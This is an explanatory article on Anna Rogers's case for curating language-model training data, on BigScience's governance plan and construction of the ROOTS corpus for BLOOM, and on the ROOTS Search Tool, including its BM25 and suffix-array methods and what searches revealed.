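# Anna Rogers and BigScience: governing, documenting and searching the ROOTS training corpus

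## Anna Rogers, BigScience and the case for choosing training data deliberately (2021)

Anna Rogers is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language. In 2021, at the University of Copenhagen, she argued that the people who build language models should choose their training text deliberately and document what they chose. She also worked on the data side of BigScience, an open research workshop of more than 1,000 people that tried to do this at full scale. BigScience assembled a 1.6-terabyte multilingual collection of text called ROOTS, trained a language model called BLOOM on it, and released the model in 2022. Her work included data governance (the rules, roles and agreements that settle who may hold, use, inspect and remove data) and, later, a search engine that lets outsiders look up passages in ROOTS.

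### Training corpora and what outsiders cannot see

A training corpus is the collection of text from which a language model learns. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, an announcement by CNRS, France's national research organisation, describes the procedure. The model predicts the next word of a text, a program checks the prediction against the actual word, and the result is used to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Everything the model learns at this stage comes from the corpus.

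These corpora have long been too large for anyone to read. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, traced the growth from 6 billion words of news for word2vec in 2013 to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, compared the 3.3 billion words used to train Google's BERT with the 1.4 trillion tokens used for DeepMind's Chinchilla. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 25 years to finish BERT's corpus and roughly 8,000 years to finish Chinchilla's.

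The developers have not read such a corpus either. They download web pages in bulk, often from archives such as Common Crawl, and leave most of the selection to automatic filters. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) note in *BLOOM* that this process usually loses information about who wrote a text and where it came from.

People who hold a model's training corpus can at least search it. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) point out in *The ROOTS Search Tool* that everyone else is unable to answer basic questions about the model. For example, a fluent paragraph that the model produces may be new, or it may be memorization, the verbatim reproduction of text from the corpus, and only a comparison with the corpus can show which. Similarly, if the questions or answers in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) were already in the corpus, which is called benchmark contamination, a high score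 may reflect little more than recall.

Authors cannot learn whether a developer used their work, let alone refuse. The compilers of BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train BERT, had not asked the writers for permission and eventually took the collection down. The choice of data also affects whose language a model learns. OpenAI chose the text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that people had shared on Reddit. Among Reddit's users in the United States, 67% were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Outsiders could notice this skew only because OpenAI had described how it chose the text.

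### "Changing the World by Changing the Data"

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of ever larger models trained on poorly examined text, which one critic dismissed as advocacy. Rogers (2021) joined the debate later that year with *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, which collects the arguments for and against curating data and argues that the two sides were disputing the wrong question. She uses "curation" to mean any choice about what goes into a dataset, whether it concerns what people say, how they say it, or who they are.

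The case for curation starts from the premise that a model is a representation of its data. The clearest example is privacy. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that GPT-2 could memorize personal contact details that appeared on only a few web pages. Rogers observes that users want models to memorize some other facts, such as those about presidents. Someone therefore has to decide, when choosing the data, what a model should not retain about private citizens.

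Models also absorb social stereotypes from their training text and can amplify them. Attackers can exploit the data as well. Eric Wallace and colleagues found phrases that made a question-answering system respond "to kill American people" to any why-question. The phrases worked across different models, so the weakness was in the training data. Evaluation also requires choices about data. OpenAI tried to remove from GPT-3's corpus any documents that overlapped with test questions, but only partly succeeded. The attempt raised the question of what data a general-purpose model can safely do without.

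Rogers also argued that models learn language itself unevenly from web text. RoBERTa, a 2019 model, learned English irregular verbs from fewer than 10 million tokens. After 30 billion, it still struggled with island effects, the constraints that rule out questions such as "What did she hear the claim that he ate?" Rogers inferred that developers have to supply a strong enough signal for whatever they want a model to learn. This is the most dated part of her case, because it rests on models from around 2018 to 2020 that far more capable systems have replaced. Her points about privacy, bias and test overlap do not depend on how capable the model is.

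She considers six objections. The NLP researcher Yoav Goldberg had argued that some models should reflect language as people actually use it. Rogers agrees, and adds that a corpus of Reddit links is a sound basis for studying Reddit users, but she objects to builders presenting the resulting model as general-purpose. A reviewer of her own paper objected that training sets are now so large that they are no longer samples. She replies that anything short of all human speech is a sample, and a skewed one, because people have unequal access to technology and much conversation takes place inside closed platforms such as Facebook. She also considers the objection that no dataset can be perfect, and replies that datasets can still be improved.

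An alternative to curation is to let a model see hateful text, learn to recognise it, and suppress it in its output. Rogers accepted that this might work better and called it an empirical question, but noted that testing such a filter would take much of the same data work. A related objection is that curation runs against the history of artificial intelligence, in which systems improved as researchers stopped feeding them knowledge by hand and let them find patterns in bulk data. Rogers replied that the systems remained brittle outside the cases their data covered, and that successes in chess and Go came from closed worlds with known rules. Events since 2021 have favoured the objection on capability, but they have done less to settle her other question of whether builders can tell in what circumstances a model is safe to use.

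The most serious objection concerns authority, because someone who curates a corpus has to decide whose words, categories and values belong in it. Neither linguistics nor social science has a ready answer, and the categories vary from place to place. People face discrimination over skin tone in both India and the United States, but it stands for race in the United States and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. Rogers calls the objection entirely valid. She replies that it is an argument against imposing one set of choices on everyone, and that the danger is real when a widely used commercial system rests on choices its makers have not made explicit. Builders should therefore document what and whom their data represents. She hoped that companies would come to compete on how well they served a particular community.

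The reply is good but limited. Documentation lets people see a choice without giving them any say in it, and it helps only where builders are willing to publish.

Rogers's main conclusion is that a builder who takes whatever text is easiest to get has also made a selection, and this does not depend on who is right in these disputes. She argues that there is no "language in general", only the speech of particular people, and that a corpus of British English gathered only in London would misrepresent the rest of the country. The compilers of the British National Corpus sampled many genres, documented their speakers and negotiated copyright exceptions with publishers. A scraped corpus mixes voices in proportions that nobody has measured, which is why she holds that no corpus is neutral. Le Scao and colleagues give an example of accidental selection, in which a block list meant to remove pornography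 from one web corpus also suppressed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

Such choices affect more than the model, because people learn language from what they read, and GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day in 2021. Rogers says the remaining debate is over "how much thinking we want to invest into changing our world."

If every corpus reflects choices, its builders are responsible for them. It does not follow that careful choices produce better models than careless ones, and Rogers leaves that question to experiment.

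### A checklist for individual papers

Rogers put much of the blame on the field's incentives. At the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the machine learning track drew nearly three times as many submissions as the track for datasets and evaluation. She proposed dedicated tracks and prizes for data work, and more teaching about language and society. Later in 2021, with the computer scientist Timothy Baldwin and Kobi Leins of King's College London, she addressed what each research paper should disclose.

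Rogers and colleagues begin with principles that most researchers accept: respect for copyright and terms of use, privacy, transparency towards the people in the data, reproducibility, and the avoidance of harm. These principles conflict. For instance, Twitter let researchers distribute only tweet identifiers. This gave users the most control over their posts, but it ruled out anonymisation and made datasets shrink over time.

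The checklist leaves such conflicts in place and has authors state how they dealt with them. Authors who reuse a dataset explain why they chose it and whether their use fits its original purpose and licence. Those who release a new one have more to declare:

- the legal basis for processing and distributing the data;
- the full collection protocol, including efforts to pay human workers fairly;
- the population behind the text, any personal information, and the harms that could follow;
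- the terms on which others may safely reuse the data or models;
- whether an ethics board approved the collection.

One item targets a loophole that researchers sometimes use, obtaining data under a research exemption and then publishing it, or a model built from it, under a licence that permits commercial use. University ethics boards were unlikely to catch this, since fewer than 0.8% of NLP studies published since 2006 had sought their approval.

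Authors who submit to ACL conferences now fill in a comparable form, the Responsible NLP Checklist, which *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) reproduces. The checklist has questions on licences, intended use, personal information and documentation, and a warning, very close to the 2021 wording, that derivatives of data accessed for research should not be used outside research.

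Rogers and colleagues admitted that their 2021 proposal did not specify what pay was fair or which legal grounds justified using text without consent. They listed web-scraped corpora among the unsolved problems. On their reading of European privacy law, a company training a commercial model could rely only on its "legitimate interest", which would have to outweigh the interests of the people in the data. Copyright was a separate obstacle, because training involves copying. They pointed to BigScience for work in progress on privacy.

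### BigScience

BigScience grew out of discussions in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS, which built and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to BigScience's *Short history*, the founders applied for 5 million hours of computing time in February 2021 and decided to run the project as a year-long research workshop once more than 200 people had joined. The launch event was in May.

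In *BigScience*, a retrospective by participants, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain that the workshop was a response to companies training most very large models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people most exposed to harm. The workshop set out to build a model of similar size to GPT-3 in what a programme published by the French computing association Teratec called a "transparent, public and collaborative manner".

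Counts of the participants differ. Jernite and colleagues report more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, while Le Scao and colleagues report over 1,200 registrations and 38 countries. The lower country figure probably describes a narrower group, since a map of 38 countries by Akiki and colleagues covers 308 contributors. They could trace a direct contribution to a released product for only 365 people.

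The work began with 10 proposed working groups and ended with 30, on subjects from model architecture and evaluation to law and carbon footprint. Several groups worked on data, covering sourcing, governance, privacy and tools. They did much of this work in parallel because the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. In principle the governance rules should have come first, since they determine which sources a project may use.

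BigScience was also not a legal entity, so it could not pay contributors or buy licences for text. It was only partly independent of industry, because Hugging Face filled many of the gaps with its own staff, including two programme managers. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without those resources.

The model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 natural and 13 programming languages. BigScience trained it on Jean Zay for three and a half months and released it in early July 2022. According to Le Scao and colleagues, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience. Unlike OpenAI, which did not release GPT-3's parameters, BigScience published BLOOM's, along with the architecture, the training log and a catalogue of the data, under a licence that prohibits malicious use.

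### Rogers's recorded part

Rogers was one of hundreds of contributors, and her documented role was fairly modest. BigScience's list of working groups, to which participants added their own names, includes her as a member of the Privacy group. That group was to organise a hackathon on personal information and remove it from the final training data. She was not one of the group's chairs, and she is not on the member list of the main data governance group.

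Rogers is the fourth of 21 authors on the governance paper by Jernite and colleagues. She is one of several dozen authors on *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) and the last of eight on the search tool paper by Piktus and colleagues.

The BLOOM paper lists Rogers only under "Dataset". She is not among the "Major Contributors", a heading that Le Scao and colleagues reserve for people without whom BLOOM would not have happened or who gave BigScience more than 20% of their time. The "Dataset" heading covers everyone who helped to source, organise or process the data, including everyone who wrote the governance or ROOTS paper, so her listing there does not show that she took on any further task.

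In 2023 Rogers, by then an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, gave a talk on the governance lessons of BigScience. The abstract, on the website of the research group Rycolab, links these lessons to the spread of commercial products such as ChatGPT, which made it more important to source training data transparently and to investigate it. She described the investigation of ROOTS as still under way.

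## The plan for governing language data, and how ROOTS was built (2021 to 2022)

Rogers's proposal that builders document their data gave the people in the data no say over it. BigScience's data governance group took up that problem with a plan that would let people and institutions keep some control over their text after others had collected it for training. Jernite and colleagues, including Rogers, published the plan in 2022, but BigScience carried out only part of it.

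### Agreeing on values

The group started with about ten people and wanted a basic set of values within two months. One of its leaders went through BigScience's early planning documents in date order, highlighting each value named in them and noting where one seemed to be implied. After discussing these passages, the members wrote definitions together and then chose a label for each.

The final list has eight entries: inclusion and non-discrimination; autonomy, consent and contestation; privacy; just rewards; licensing and attribution; local knowledge; participation; and beneficence. Contestation is people's right to object to their data being included and to have it removed. The entry on just rewards came from participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, who warned that outsiders could exploit fully open data.

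Jernite and colleagues knew that a few dozen researchers could not speak for the world's language users. They compared their list of values with the main human rights treaties, which support non-discrimination, privacy and a share in benefits. But they accepted that scholars dispute whether the treaties' idea of the human is universal, and that human rights debates have mostly concerned individuals and states, whereas text also passes between communities and companies. They therefore added local knowledge and participation, so that people in each region could interpret and revise the values. The list has few rules for conflicts between values, but avoiding harm overrides everything else, and local interpretations prevail in local decisions.

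### Six roles and a chain of contracts

The framework has six roles, and one institution may fill several of them:

- **Rights-holders** are the people whom a text describes and those who wrote or own it.
- **Providers**, such as publishers, libraries and archives, bring text into the structure.
- **Hosts** store the text, preferably in the region it comes from, and control access to it.
- **Modelers** apply to use it for research or training.
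- **The data stewardship organization** brings all the others together and supplies template contracts and shared tools, but signs none of the contracts itself.
- **Helpers** are lawyers and advocacy groups who advise on rights and regulations.

Suppose a newspaper in Nairobi prints a nurse's phone number in an article about a clinic. The newspaper owns the copyright and the nurse has a right to privacy, so both are rights-holders. The newspaper is also the provider, and its agreement with the host, a Kenyan university, allows only research use. The university tries to remove personal information and may give the newspaper a cleaned copy in return. A team in Paris then applies to train a model on the university's collection. The team's contract includes the newspaper's restriction, any that the university has added, and a ban on passing the text to anyone else. Jernite and colleagues call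 this "contractual flow-down", because each party passes on the conditions it received along with its own.

If the university overlooked the phone number, the nurse can ask it to remove the article. Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts to be close to providers partly because of such requests, since the two would then share a legal system and a similar idea of a legitimate objection. After the university deletes the article, the Paris team still has a copy of the data that includes it. The team's contract can require it to replace that copy with the university's current version after a set time, which removes the article there too.

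Deleting data from the corpus does not remove it from a model that the team has already trained. Jernite and colleagues published a template for the contract between provider and host. When such a contract ends, both sides have 14 days to stop using the data and must then delete it, but any "derived work" they have already completed is unaffected. A model that had memorized the nurse's number could go on producing it.

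The template, a first version, makes the provider's permission irrevocable and perpetual in one clause but lets either side withdraw with 60 days' notice in another. It also rules out fees and royalties, so a provider's only rewards are attribution and whatever by-products the host agrees to share, which is a limited form of "just rewards".

### Why removal depends on a ban on copying

Jernite and colleagues argue that deletion is only meaningful if nobody else has a copy. If a thousand researchers have downloaded the article, little changes when the university erases its own version. After the compilers of BookCorpus took it down, for example, others set out to replicate it. BigScience therefore ruled out direct downloads from within the structure. *Information for Data Custodians*, its slide deck for prospective hosts and providers, explains that the group did not want any sharing it could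 not track. Hosts and providers could still do as they liked with their data elsewhere.

Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) argued in *Social Context of LLMs* that research confined to freely shareable text excludes communities who would contribute if they could keep control of their data. The researchers wanted others to check results through standard statistics and visualisations of the data, and to apply for access to the text when those were not enough.

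The case for open corpora is that outsiders can study and test the full text. Google left C4, the web corpus behind its T5 model, unreleased for almost two years, and outside scholars could study it only after the Allen Institute for AI recreated and shared it. Baack, Biderman and colleagues argue in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) that open corpora help small developers compete and let auditors run tests that involve altering the training data, which can't be done with summary statistics.

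Baack and colleagues admit that a dataset will not stay identical for the next researcher if people can withdraw from it at any time. They recommend that builders plan for removal requests from the start and encourage users to switch to the updated version. Such encouragement is weaker than a contract, but anyone who wants to audit a restricted corpus needs permission from the institution that holds it.

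The two camps are closer than this suggests, and Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI co-wrote both papers. Baack and colleagues mainly have public domain and openly licensed text in mind, and accept restricted access for more personal material, such as recordings of living singers. Open release works well for text that nobody is likely to withdraw, but much of ROOTS was not that kind of text.

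### The 62% that participants chose

BigScience began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent participants could add another language if they agreed to select its sources and guide its processing. ROOTS gained Basque and Catalan under this rule, but it has no German, Japanese or Russian.

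Laurençon and colleagues report that participants found sources through hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and Machine Learning Tokyo. People entered sources for their languages into a shared catalogue and documented each one. The catalogue reached 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Participants then gathered the text, much of it from existing research datasets and collections such as Wikipedia, United Nations documents, film subtitles and scientific papers.

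The BigScience team collected text from websites by what they called pseudo-crawling, which meant looking up pages in 18 snapshots that Common Crawl had archived in 2020 and 2021 instead of visiting the sites. They started with 614 domain names and extracted text from 539. They removed scripts, headers, footers and short fragments, then deleted any line that appeared on more than 1% of a site's pages, since such lines are usually menus.

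Automatic cleaning can easily destroy good text, so the team built a viewer that displays documents before and after each step. On one news site, the first version of the cleaning left only 7 megabytes, and the team saw in the viewer that it was deleting the articles themselves. The site had changed its addresses between snapshots, so the same article appeared several times and its lines looked like a repeated template. When the team removed duplicate addresses first, 134 megabytes remained.

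The team also missed a bug that restricted the computer code it took from GitHub to projects under GPL licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share the source code on the same terms. Laurençon and colleagues mention the bug in a single sentence. It must have excluded the many projects with more permissive licences, making the code less representative than the team intended. Nearly 32% of the remaining code consisted of near-duplicates.

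### The 38% from OSCAR

The rest of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a multilingual collection that other researchers had extracted from Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues used the version based on the February 2021 snapshot. They concede that this conflicts with BigScience's commitment to consent and privacy, because it is nearly impossible to identify everyone who wrote the pages in a bulk crawl and ask for their consent.

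They gave two reasons for including a web crawl. Earlier large models had relied heavily on web crawls, and a model trained without one would have been hard to compare with them. BigScience also lacked about a third of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing time. These reasons concern the model's quality and usefulness and don't address the objection about consent.

The team used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which native speakers could set the filters. Each filter scores a document and discards it if the score passes a cutoff. One filter checks for function words such as "the" and "of", because pages written to attract search engines contain few of them. Another measures perplexity, or how badly a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts the text. The speakers set the perplexity cutoff leniently so that the corpus would not come to resemble Wikipedia.

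The repetition filter counts how often each run of *n* characters occurs in a document, where native speakers choose *n*. It adds up the counts for the *k* most frequent runs and divides by the total number of runs. Laurençon and colleagues give the example "ok ok good ok" with *n* = 3, which has 11 runs, 9 of them different. They set *k* to the square root of the number of different runs, rounded down, which here is 3. The three most frequent runs occur twice, twice and once, so the score is 5/11. Short texts would score too high if *k* were always 1, as would very long texts if the filter counted every run that occurs at least twice.

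The flagged-word filter was the riskiest, since a block list had earlier suppressed LGBTQ+ text in another web corpus. BigScience asked native speakers to keep on the list only words that people consistently use in a pornographic sense, and to leave out medical terms, insults, and all words for race or sexual orientation. This filter removed about 1% of documents in each language. All the filters together removed 17.2% of the English documents, 5.2% of the Basque, and 48.8% of the Bengali.

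The team then looked for duplicates, because a model trained without them performs better and memorizes less. It first compared compact fingerprints of whole documents and identified about 0.7% of the documents as near-copies. Fingerprints produced false matches among long documents, so for those over 6,000 characters the team searched for long identical passages instead. In this second step, duplicates made up 21.67% of the bytes on average, ranging from 10.61% to 32.30%.

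### Personal information

BigScience did less to protect privacy in ROOTS than it had hoped. Volunteers built a tool called muliwai that uses language models to recognise names and other identifying details in more than 100 languages, and translates sentences back and forth to check the results. The team decided against using it on ROOTS because the corpus was too large, nobody could fully assess how the changes would affect the text as training material, and the reserved computing time was approaching.

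The team fell back on regular expressions, patterns that match strings of a certain shape, to replace phone and card numbers, email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses. Names, which have no fixed shape, stayed in. Members argued a good deal over even this limited list. Jernite, Pai and colleagues recall that members had to weigh the risk to individuals against the model's ability to learn how people write numbers and dates.

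The team redacted only the OSCAR portion, which it considered the most dangerous. It left other web text unredacted, including the pseudo-crawled sites and WuDao, a web corpus that supplied much of the Chinese text. Piktus and colleagues add that the stored copy of OSCAR still contains the original details, because the team applied its redaction patterns only when preparing the data for training.

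### What ROOTS contains, and who can see it

English makes up 30.03% of ROOTS, followed by Simplified Chinese (16.16%), French (12.9%) and Spanish (10.85%). Almost half of the 46 natural languages are African, but those 22 languages total only about 0.4 gigabytes, less than 0.03% of the corpus, and more than half of that is Swahili. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, which is less text than a short novel. The number of languages is therefore a poor guide to how well a model could learn most of them. Laurençon and colleagues also acknowledge that their reliance on fairly large digitised sources over-represents privileged speakers within each language.

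BigScience documented ROOTS with a card for each component dataset, an interactive map of the languages by size, and the processing code, including the cutoffs for each language. The team also checked the data with BLOOM's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model. A tokenizer trained on ROOTS splits unfamiliar text into more pieces per byte, so an unusually high count could indicate a mislabelled language or a crawling error.

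Access to the text itself is more limited. BigScience released 223 of the 498 components under gated access, which requires people to apply and accept the project's ethical charter. It withheld the others because of their licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original custodians, and invited researchers with a relevant project to apply for the whole corpus. This arrangement is less open than advocates of open corpora want, but more open than the original plan, because people who accept the charter can obtain the released components directly.

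### How much of the plan survived

BigScience carried out the parts of the plan it could do alone. It obtained explicit permission from some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. It also kept the sources separate until late in the processing so that it could handle each one individually. Piktus and colleagues describe the result as a partial implementation, consisting of documentation, privacy tools, agreements with custodians and access for specific purposes.

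The network of hosts and the removal procedure were less successful. An early project page, BigScience's *Data Governance*, described a plan for hosts to serve their data for at least a year, and listed the procedure for removal requests as an open question. In June 2022, a few weeks before BLOOM's release, Jernite, Pai and colleagues wrote that they were still building the organisation. The following year Piktus and colleagues reported that the governance structure had operated only during the workshop. They thought removal requests might be honoured if a later project relied on the same hosts and agreements. The nurse in Nairobi would therefore have had a right on paper but no permanent body to enforce it. Finding her article could also have been difficult, because the records attached to the texts are inconsistent and include web addresses only for the pseudo-crawled sites.

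The computing deadline and the lack of a legal entity or a budget explain much of this. Akiki and colleagues point out that BigScience could have trained a multilingual model with far fewer people by filtering a collection such as OSCAR, but that this would have defeated its aims of responsibility and inclusion. The reliance on volunteers also mattered, because a removal procedure needs someone to answer requests for as long as the data exists. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023), a comparison of three open AI collaborations, found that BigScience's members kept working together after the workshop, but less intensely.

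Outsiders have nevertheless judged the governance work favourably. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, credits BigScience with pioneering norms for governance and licensing. *Data Governance for the Machine Learning Pipeline*, a chapter in the online handbook The Turing Way, recommends the catalogue as a governance tool. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses ROOTS to show how builders can record a dataset's biases and limitations in a form that software can read. This praise is for the norms, the catalogue and the documentation, which others can adopt without BigScience's help, and does not show that the scheme for hosts and removal would have worked.

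BigCode, a follow-up project on models for computer code, made more progress on removal. Baack and colleagues cite its tool for checking whether one's code is in the training dataset, The Stack, and its procedure for removing code. BigCode had an easier task because a GitHub account is reasonable proof that someone controls a piece of code, whereas a person who appears in a newspaper article has no equivalent account.

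## The ROOTS Search Tool: how it works and what it found (2022 to 2023)

In February 2023 Piktus and colleagues, including Rogers, described the ROOTS Search Tool, a website that worked like an ordinary search engine but covered only BLOOM's training corpus. Users did not need to know how to program or to apply for access to the corpus. The tool let people check whether the corpus contained their text, which they had to know before they could object to its use.

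The website used fuzzy search by default, ranking passages by their relevance to the query. Users could put their query in double quotation marks to run an exact search, which returned only passages containing the query character for character.

### Fuzzy search

Documents in ROOTS can run to 282,571 words, too long for a search engine to compare sensibly with a short news item. Piktus and colleagues therefore cut every document into snippets of at most 128 words, which turned about 598 million documents into 2.17 billion snippets. They stored these in 13 indices, which list the snippets containing each word. Ten indices cover single languages, two cover the Indic and Niger-Congo groups, and one covers computer code.

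The tool ranked snippets with BM25, a standard formula in search engines. For each word in the query, BM25 computes

(k + 1) × f / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + f)

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the snippet and *L* is the snippet's length divided by the average length. The constants *k* and *b* control how much repetition and length matter. Common values are 1.2 and 0.75, as in Sourcegraph's *Keeping it boring (and relevant) with BM25F*, a post by a code-search company. The program multiplies each result by a weight for the word's rarity and adds up the products. A usual weight is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of snippets and *n* is the number that contain the word.

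Suppose that a collection has 1,000 snippets, of which 100 contain "queen" and 10 contain "Elizabeth". The weights are then 2.30 and 4.56, and a search for both words could rank three snippets like this:

| Snippet | Relative length | "queen" | "Elizabeth" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage on the Tudors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.86 |
| Short note on another Elizabeth | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5.73 |
| Passage on beekeeping | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4.08 |

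The beekeeping passage comes last because "queen" is the more common word and each repetition adds less than the one before, so five mentions count only 1.77 times as much as one.

The quality of the search varied by language. For English, French, Arabic and several others, Piktus and colleagues used software that adapts to the language, for instance by reducing words to their stems. For Basque, Vietnamese, and the Indic and Niger-Congo languages, they split the text at spaces, so a query for one form of a Swahili word would miss its other forms. The limit of 128 words per snippet apparently did not work as intended for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Chinese snippets average about 2,300 bytes, against fewer than 700 for English.

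### Exact search

For exact search, Piktus and colleagues used a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text from that position to the end. The word "banana" has six of these suffixes, one starting at each letter. In alphabetical order they are a (position 6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5) and nana (3), so the suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

To find "ana", a program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the query must be in, and repeats this on that half. All suffixes that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so the program finds positions 4 and 2 together and can count the matches without reading through the text. For a corpus of 1.6 trillion bytes, about 41 halvings are enough to locate the first match.

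Searching this quickly takes a lot of storage. Marone and Van Durme calculated in *Data Portraits* (2023) that the indices for fuzzy search on ROOTS took up 1.8 times as much space as the text. A suffix array for the web corpus C4 took up 1.92 times as much space as C4.

Exact search covered all languages at once and displayed the total number of matches. Capital letters and punctuation had to match, so it missed a quotation that differed by a comma. Fuzzy search allowed inexact matches but could be noticeably slower.

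### What users could see

Each result had an identifier containing the component dataset's name, the document number, and the position of the snippet or match within the document. Researchers with access to the corpus could use the identifier to find the full text. Piktus and colleagues also wanted to link every result to its original source, but most of ROOTS lacks the necessary web addresses.

The tool redacted personal information in all results, using an improved version of the patterns that BigScience had applied to OSCAR. A search for "gmail.com" returned passages with coloured labels in place of the addresses, so users could see that the corpus contained personal information without seeing most of it. People could also search for their own phone number, but they had to type it into someone else's website, which is why Marone and Van Durme prefer tools that run on the user's own computer.

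People could also search for their own names. The programmer Simon Willison did so in April 2023 and wrote in *ROOTS search tool* that the search had given him "an interesting insight into what it knows about me" (Willison, 2023). The search showed him what BLOOM's training data contained about him, but the model may have retained little of it.

Anyone could flag a search result and explain how it infringed their privacy or intellectual property. Piktus and colleagues collected these reports mainly to study how to run such a reporting process.

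Users saw only snippets because BigScience restricted access to the full texts. Piktus and colleagues also worried that malicious people could gather information on a subject from many sources more easily with a search engine than with the raw files. They saw short snippets, redaction and the requirement to apply for full documents as precautions against this, and believed that users had no practical way to reconstruct the corpus.

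That is probably true of the whole corpus, but less so of a single document. Marone and Van Durme warn that when a suffix array is offered as an online service, people can extract full documents from it by extending their queries step by step. Exact search on ROOTS showed the words on both sides of each match, so a user could search for the last words of one snippet to get the next.

Marone and Van Durme proposed storing only hashes, short codes computed from 50-character stretches of text. Their version for the Pile, another large corpus, takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text, and gives a false match about once in a thousand checks. Users can check whether a passage was in the corpus, but they cannot see its context or do fuzzy search. A developer could publish the hashes without publishing the corpus itself.

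### Finding out what the corpus contained

Searches were most conclusive on questions about the corpus itself. Piktus and colleagues found at least five snippets in OSCAR with arguments for the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They also found a news article whose opening paragraphs were in OSCAR but missing from ROOTS, which suggested a processing fault. According to The Decoder's *Dataset search engine aims to increase transparency of language models*, some of the slurs and hate speech came from film subtitles. The model receives these lines without the context that shows viewers a villain is speaking.

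A search could also show that BLOOM had no opportunity to learn a particular fact. ROOTS has 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, but they concern Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. Elizabeth II died in September 2022, two months after BLOOM's release. The context of a match also matters. The abbreviation "LLM" stands for "large language model" in the academic papers in ROOTS, but in OSCAR it mostly refers to a law degree or a limited liability company.

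The official list of 46 languages is incomplete. Piktus and colleagues found unlisted Danish and Ukrainian text in OSCAR, in academic papers and in data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. This matters to researchers who test how well a model handles languages it has supposedly never seen.

In *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, Bawden and Yvon (2023) report that BLOOM translated reasonably well from Italian, which is not an official ROOTS language. On a 0 to 100 scale measuring overlap with a reference translation, it scored 31.4 from Italian into French, close to the 34.4 of a specialised translation model. It scored 4.1 from Yoruba, an official ROOTS language, into English.

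Niklas Muennighoff, a BigScience participant, told Bawden and Yvon that Italian made up roughly 0.33% of ROOTS. That is more than ten times the share of all 22 African languages combined. Italian also resembles French, Spanish and Portuguese, so the hidden Italian text may not explain the whole result. Bawden and Yvon direct readers to the search tool, but it returns passages one query at a time, so it is poorly suited to estimating a language's share of the corpus.

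### Linking the corpus to BLOOM's output

Piktus and colleagues also compared text that BLOOM generated with text in ROOTS. They presented these comparisons as examples of how to use the tool, and none is a controlled experiment.

BLOOM correctly continued the "To be or not to be" soliloquy from *Hamlet*, whether it always chose the most likely next word or chose at random among the most likely ones. It failed on a less famous speech from *Macbeth* about an "earthly world" in which doing harm is often praised. Searches found at least 47 sources for the *Hamlet* passage and at least 7 for the *Macbeth* one. This fits an earlier finding by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues that the number of copies in the training data influences memorization.

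But two quotations cannot show how much repetition matters, because they differ in wording as well as frequency, and a strict search misses copies with different spelling or punctuation. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train models on corpora that differ only in how often a passage occurs.

BLOOM gave the *Macbeth* line its own ending, in which to do harm "is to do good, and to do good is to do harm". That wording does not occur in ROOTS, but Piktus and colleagues found dozens of passages with "good" and "harm" close together, many in the phrase "do more harm than good", and thought these were the likely indirect sources. Their guess is reasonable but untested. The ending also follows the pattern of the witches' "Fair is foul, and foul is fair" in the same play, a similarity that a search for the exact words would not reveal.

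The lack of an exact match is therefore weak evidence of originality, and the result depends on what counts as a match. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) counts a word produced by GPT-2 as new even if the training text contains the same word with different capitalization or without a hyphen. The researchers also searched for variant forms to address the objection that this was too generous.

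Another test used a nonsensical question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. BLOOM answered that the first time was in the late 19th century, when the bridge travelled from San Francisco to Cairo. Piktus and colleagues found no mention in ROOTS of the bridge, or anything else, being transported from San Francisco to Cairo. This makes it unlikely that BLOOM was repeating someone else's error, but does not show how it arrived at the answer.

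To test for bias, Piktus and colleagues prompted BLOOM with the words "Two Muslims walked into", which GPT-3 had completed with violence in 66% of cases in an earlier study. Four of the ten completions they sampled mentioned guns or death. Ten completions are too few to show that BLOOM is less biased, because four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

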